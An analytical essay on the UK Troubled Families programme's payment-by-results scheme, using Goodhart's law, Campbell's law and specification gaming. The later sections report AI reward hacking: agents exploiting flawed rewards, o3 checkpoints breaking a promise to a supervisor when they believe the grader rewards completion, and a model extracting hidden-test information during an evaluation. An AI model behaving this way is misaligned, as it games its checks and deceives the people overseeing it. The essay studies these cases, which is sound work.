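Commentators used the programme as a warning about targets before DCLG published the evaluation. Maitland Hudson's *Bad measures make bad data* (August 2016) blamed poorly aligned payments, weak research methods and unreliable reporting for "bafflingly high success rates". A children's-services blog post, CYP Now's *The trouble with Troubled Families*, suggested that payment by results "always ends up with distortions".

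That December, RealKM's *Why you get "results" when you pay for results* compared the councils with salespeople at the American bank Wells Fargo who had created fake accounts. The comparison goes too far, since DCLG's spot checks found mistakes but no fraud. The post doesn't mention Goodhart's law or Campbell's law, although both describe what happens to a measure once people have a reason to influence it.

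AI safety writers do not appear to have discussed the case. GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a wiki entry that applies the law to AI, instead uses a story about a Soviet factory that made large numbers of tiny shoes because officials graded it on how many it produced.

### Two laws about measures

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, relying on relationships in past data. Those relationships then broke down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's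 1997 article on auditing universities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while writing about how to evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a payment-by-results scheme in Texarkana, where contractors paid for raising pupils' test scores taught the children the answers to specific test questions.

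Goodhart's original wording fits the Troubled Families Programme poorly. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of the time. DCLG had no such regularity to begin with. Nobody had shown that a family's life changed when a child's unauthorised absence fell from just above 15% to just below it.

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law fits the programme in one respect. She observed that the more students are expected to get an upper second-class degree, the less that grade distinguishes between them. Similarly, every region of England scored between 97.9% and 100%, so the success rate could hardly distinguish good councils from bad ones.

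Campbell's law fits the case best because it concerns pressure on the people who produce the figures and does not require the indicator to have been good beforehand. But the evidence of such pressure is modest. Some councils timed their intake of families to suit the attachment fee, and a smaller number searched their records for families who had already improved.

### Sorting the mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

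The regressional kind comes from selecting on noise. In their simplest model the proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus random error, so a case with a high *M* probably has a high *G* but also a lucky error. Outcome churn works in this way. Suppose that the recorded fall in a child's absences is the sum of a lasting change and a temporary fluctuation, and that both are normally distributed around zero. Then:

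*expected lasting change = recorded change × (variance of lasting changes ÷ total variance)*

If temporary fluctuations make up three-quarters of the variance, a child who misses 20 fewer sessions has on average made a lasting improvement of only five sessions, and even that improvement might have happened without a key worker.

The damage from targeting a proxy depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error has only a weak effect, where the proxy overstates the goal. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores can accompany worse results. The programme looks more like the weak case, since there is no evidence that the families with the best records were doing worst.

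Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a proxy so far that it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. The programme shows little sign of this. A council earned the same whether a child's unauthorised absence fell to 14% or to zero, so it had no financial reason to pursue extreme values. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends limits of this kind, treating the metric as a standard to reach rather than a quantity to maximise. DCLG's scheme had that safeguard, but a standard that many families would reach anyway offers no protection against deadweight.

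In the causal form of Goodhart's law, an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal. For example, a key worker might raise a child's attendance by driving them to school every morning while nothing changed at home. But this explanation applies only if the programme improved attendance, and the evaluators could not detect an improvement.

The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law involves people with goals of their own. Its best-known form is the cobra effect, named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Nobody has accused councils of the equivalent, which would be creating truants. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a "non-causal" version, in which the incentive leads people to select favourable cases without changing anything. Claiming payment for families from a pool larger than the quota fits this description, though DCLG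 had told councils to take on extra families. "Adversarial" better describes the councils that looked for improvements other services had already achieved.

### A failure that needed no optimisation

The main difficulty with calling this a Goodhart case is that the measure would have failed even if councils had not optimised for it. The payment rule had no baseline, so even a council that ignored the financial incentive would have claimed for families that would have improved without the programme.

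Regressional Goodhart is a fair description of churn. DCLG arguably did the selecting itself when it set a threshold, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's model that is enough, even if the councils do nothing strategic. But deadweight does not depend on noise. Suppose every boy who truants at 14 stops at 15. The records would be perfectly accurate and the improvement would last, but a council that enrolled these boys at 14 would be paid for each of them without having had any effect.

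Councils' high counts in 2024–25, the year payment by results ended, also suggest that such scores did not depend on the payments. This is only a rough test, because the rules had changed since phase one and councils still had reputations to protect.

The missing baseline was therefore a mistake in the design of the measure. Pressure on councils probably increased the overstatement, but no one has measured by how much.

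### Specification gaming

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming", which puts less weight on the history of the measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for such results, because the learning algorithm has done what it was built to do.

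Read literally, the definition of specification gaming covers the programme, because about 95% of the claims DCLG checked met the written criteria but the evaluators did not find the intended effect. However, the robot flipped the block because of the reward. Calling the councils' conduct gaming in the same sense would require showing that the payments changed how they acted.

The evidence for that is partial. The MJ, a local government magazine, quoted the evaluators' finding that the payment framework and targets "were thought to have resulted in certain perverse incentives". This finding reports what people in local government believed. The effect of the attachment fee on intake is better documented, and it has a parallel in AI. Designers sometimes give an agent small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that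 earned such rewards for hitting green blocks and learned to circle through the same blocks without finishing the race. An attachment fee also pays for a step towards the goal, but a council could not collect it repeatedly for the same family.

### An experiment that varied the reward

AI researchers can test whether a reward changes behaviour by altering what the system has learned about the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a grader scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This training run included no safety training.

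Researchers made two copies of an early version of an AI model and two of a late one, then trained each copy further on invented documents such as memos and news articles. For one copy of each version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, the researchers reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

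| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. They also tested four versions of o3 on trivial coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or company leaders. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties.

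As a side effect of the method, both sets of documents in the early version cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Grader-following also increased less on some coding tasks than on others. Still, the 78-point gap between two copies of the same model is strong evidence that beliefs about the reward affected its behaviour on this task.

DCLG had no comparable evidence about councils because it offered them all the same tariff. To get such evidence, it would have needed to pay some councils, chosen at random, for attendance and others for something else, and then see whether their work differed.

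### Councils and AI systems

Council staff had professional reasons to help families, regardless of what the programme paid. The Harvard Kennedy School describes one council whose programme worked with the police to identify children at risk of sexual exploitation, although phase one did not pay for this work in itself. DCLG also expected councils to pay 60% of the cost of helping a family, whereas an AI system in training has no budget of its own to lose.

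Councils also did not go through anything like reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model in favour of whatever scored well. The nearest equivalent was the rule that a council had to turn around three-quarters of its families before it could enter phase two. That rule gave councils a reason to claim success, but it did not automatically spread the methods of the councils that claimed the most.

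The researchers in the Lego example wanted a stacked block and had every reason to notice that they had not got one. The most important difference here is that a high score also suited DCLG, the department paying for it, because it had publicly promised to turn around 120,000 families. Campbell called a similar problem the "overadvocacy trap", in which backers promise too much to win support for a programme and then have reason to fear an evaluation even if the programme is good.

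A closer AI comparison is a developer reporting its own model's benchmark results. The developer is well placed to discover an inflated score but benefits from publishing a high one.

### What might have worked better

Paying only for results better than those of a comparison group, as in the reoffending pilot, is the most direct way to address deadweight, but a council can also beat its comparison group by chance. Phase one's average quota was about 776 families per council. Suppose half of all families would improve without help, and each council has a comparison group as large as its own caseload. An average council would need to beat its comparison group by about five percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, and a council with 100 families would need to beat it by about 14.

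An average-sized council that really improved outcomes by five points would therefore pass the test, and be paid, only about half the time. If no council had any effect, about four of the 152 would still pass by luck. Councils would also wait longer for their money. DCLG published the evaluation 17 months after phase one ended, and few councils could run a service for that long without knowing whether they would be paid. Councils would still gain from choosing families who were likely to improve for reasons that the records did not show.

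Another option is to keep some of the payment criteria secret. Manheim argues that people can't game a metric they don't know about, but that they gradually learn what it is by seeing which results earn rewards, and that secrecy can seem unfair. Councils would also find it hard to budget for a payment based on unknown criteria. AI developers have a similar problem keeping test details secret. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

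In phase one, the share of children in care was a public outcome, but councils received no payment for improving it. Programme families still did significantly better on it than the comparison group. One would expect the opposite if councils had neglected unpaid outcomes in favour of paid ones. The result was fragile, but it is slight evidence against the idea that the tariff badly distorted councils' work. Even for unpaid outcomes, a comparison group is needed to judge whether the programme had an effect.

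Random audits are cheaper, but they deter only the kinds of gaming they can detect. At phase one's checking rate of about 2%, a council making an invalid claim for £2,100 would expect to repay about £42, not counting any wider review the error might trigger. The UK government's *Troubled Families Annual Report 2021* records two audits of each area during phase two and says 92% of the checked claims were valid. Audits could have exposed retrospective claims if officials had compared the date of each improvement with the date the family joined, but they can't detect deadweight.

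The government could also have dropped outcome payments altogether. The Department for Communities and Local Government confirmed in March 2017 that it was reviewing them after warnings about perverse incentives. The UK government's *Supporting disadvantaged families* argued that the payments were worth keeping because they made services concentrate on "real, tangible changes" instead of unfocused work. Dropping them would have lost that benefit, but it was probably smaller than it sounds. In 2013 more than half of the councils that answered the National Audit Office were planning to spend only their attachment fees, so results payments can't have had much influence on their budgets.

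Paying councils up front and measuring the effect nationally would have avoided most of these problems. DCLG wanted only about a third of families to start in the first year, so councils could have drawn lots to decide which families started first and compared them with those still waiting. With 10,000 families in each group, a difference of about 1.4 percentage points would have been statistically significant. Some families in urgent need would have waited while others with milder problems got help, unless councils exempted the urgent cases from the draw.
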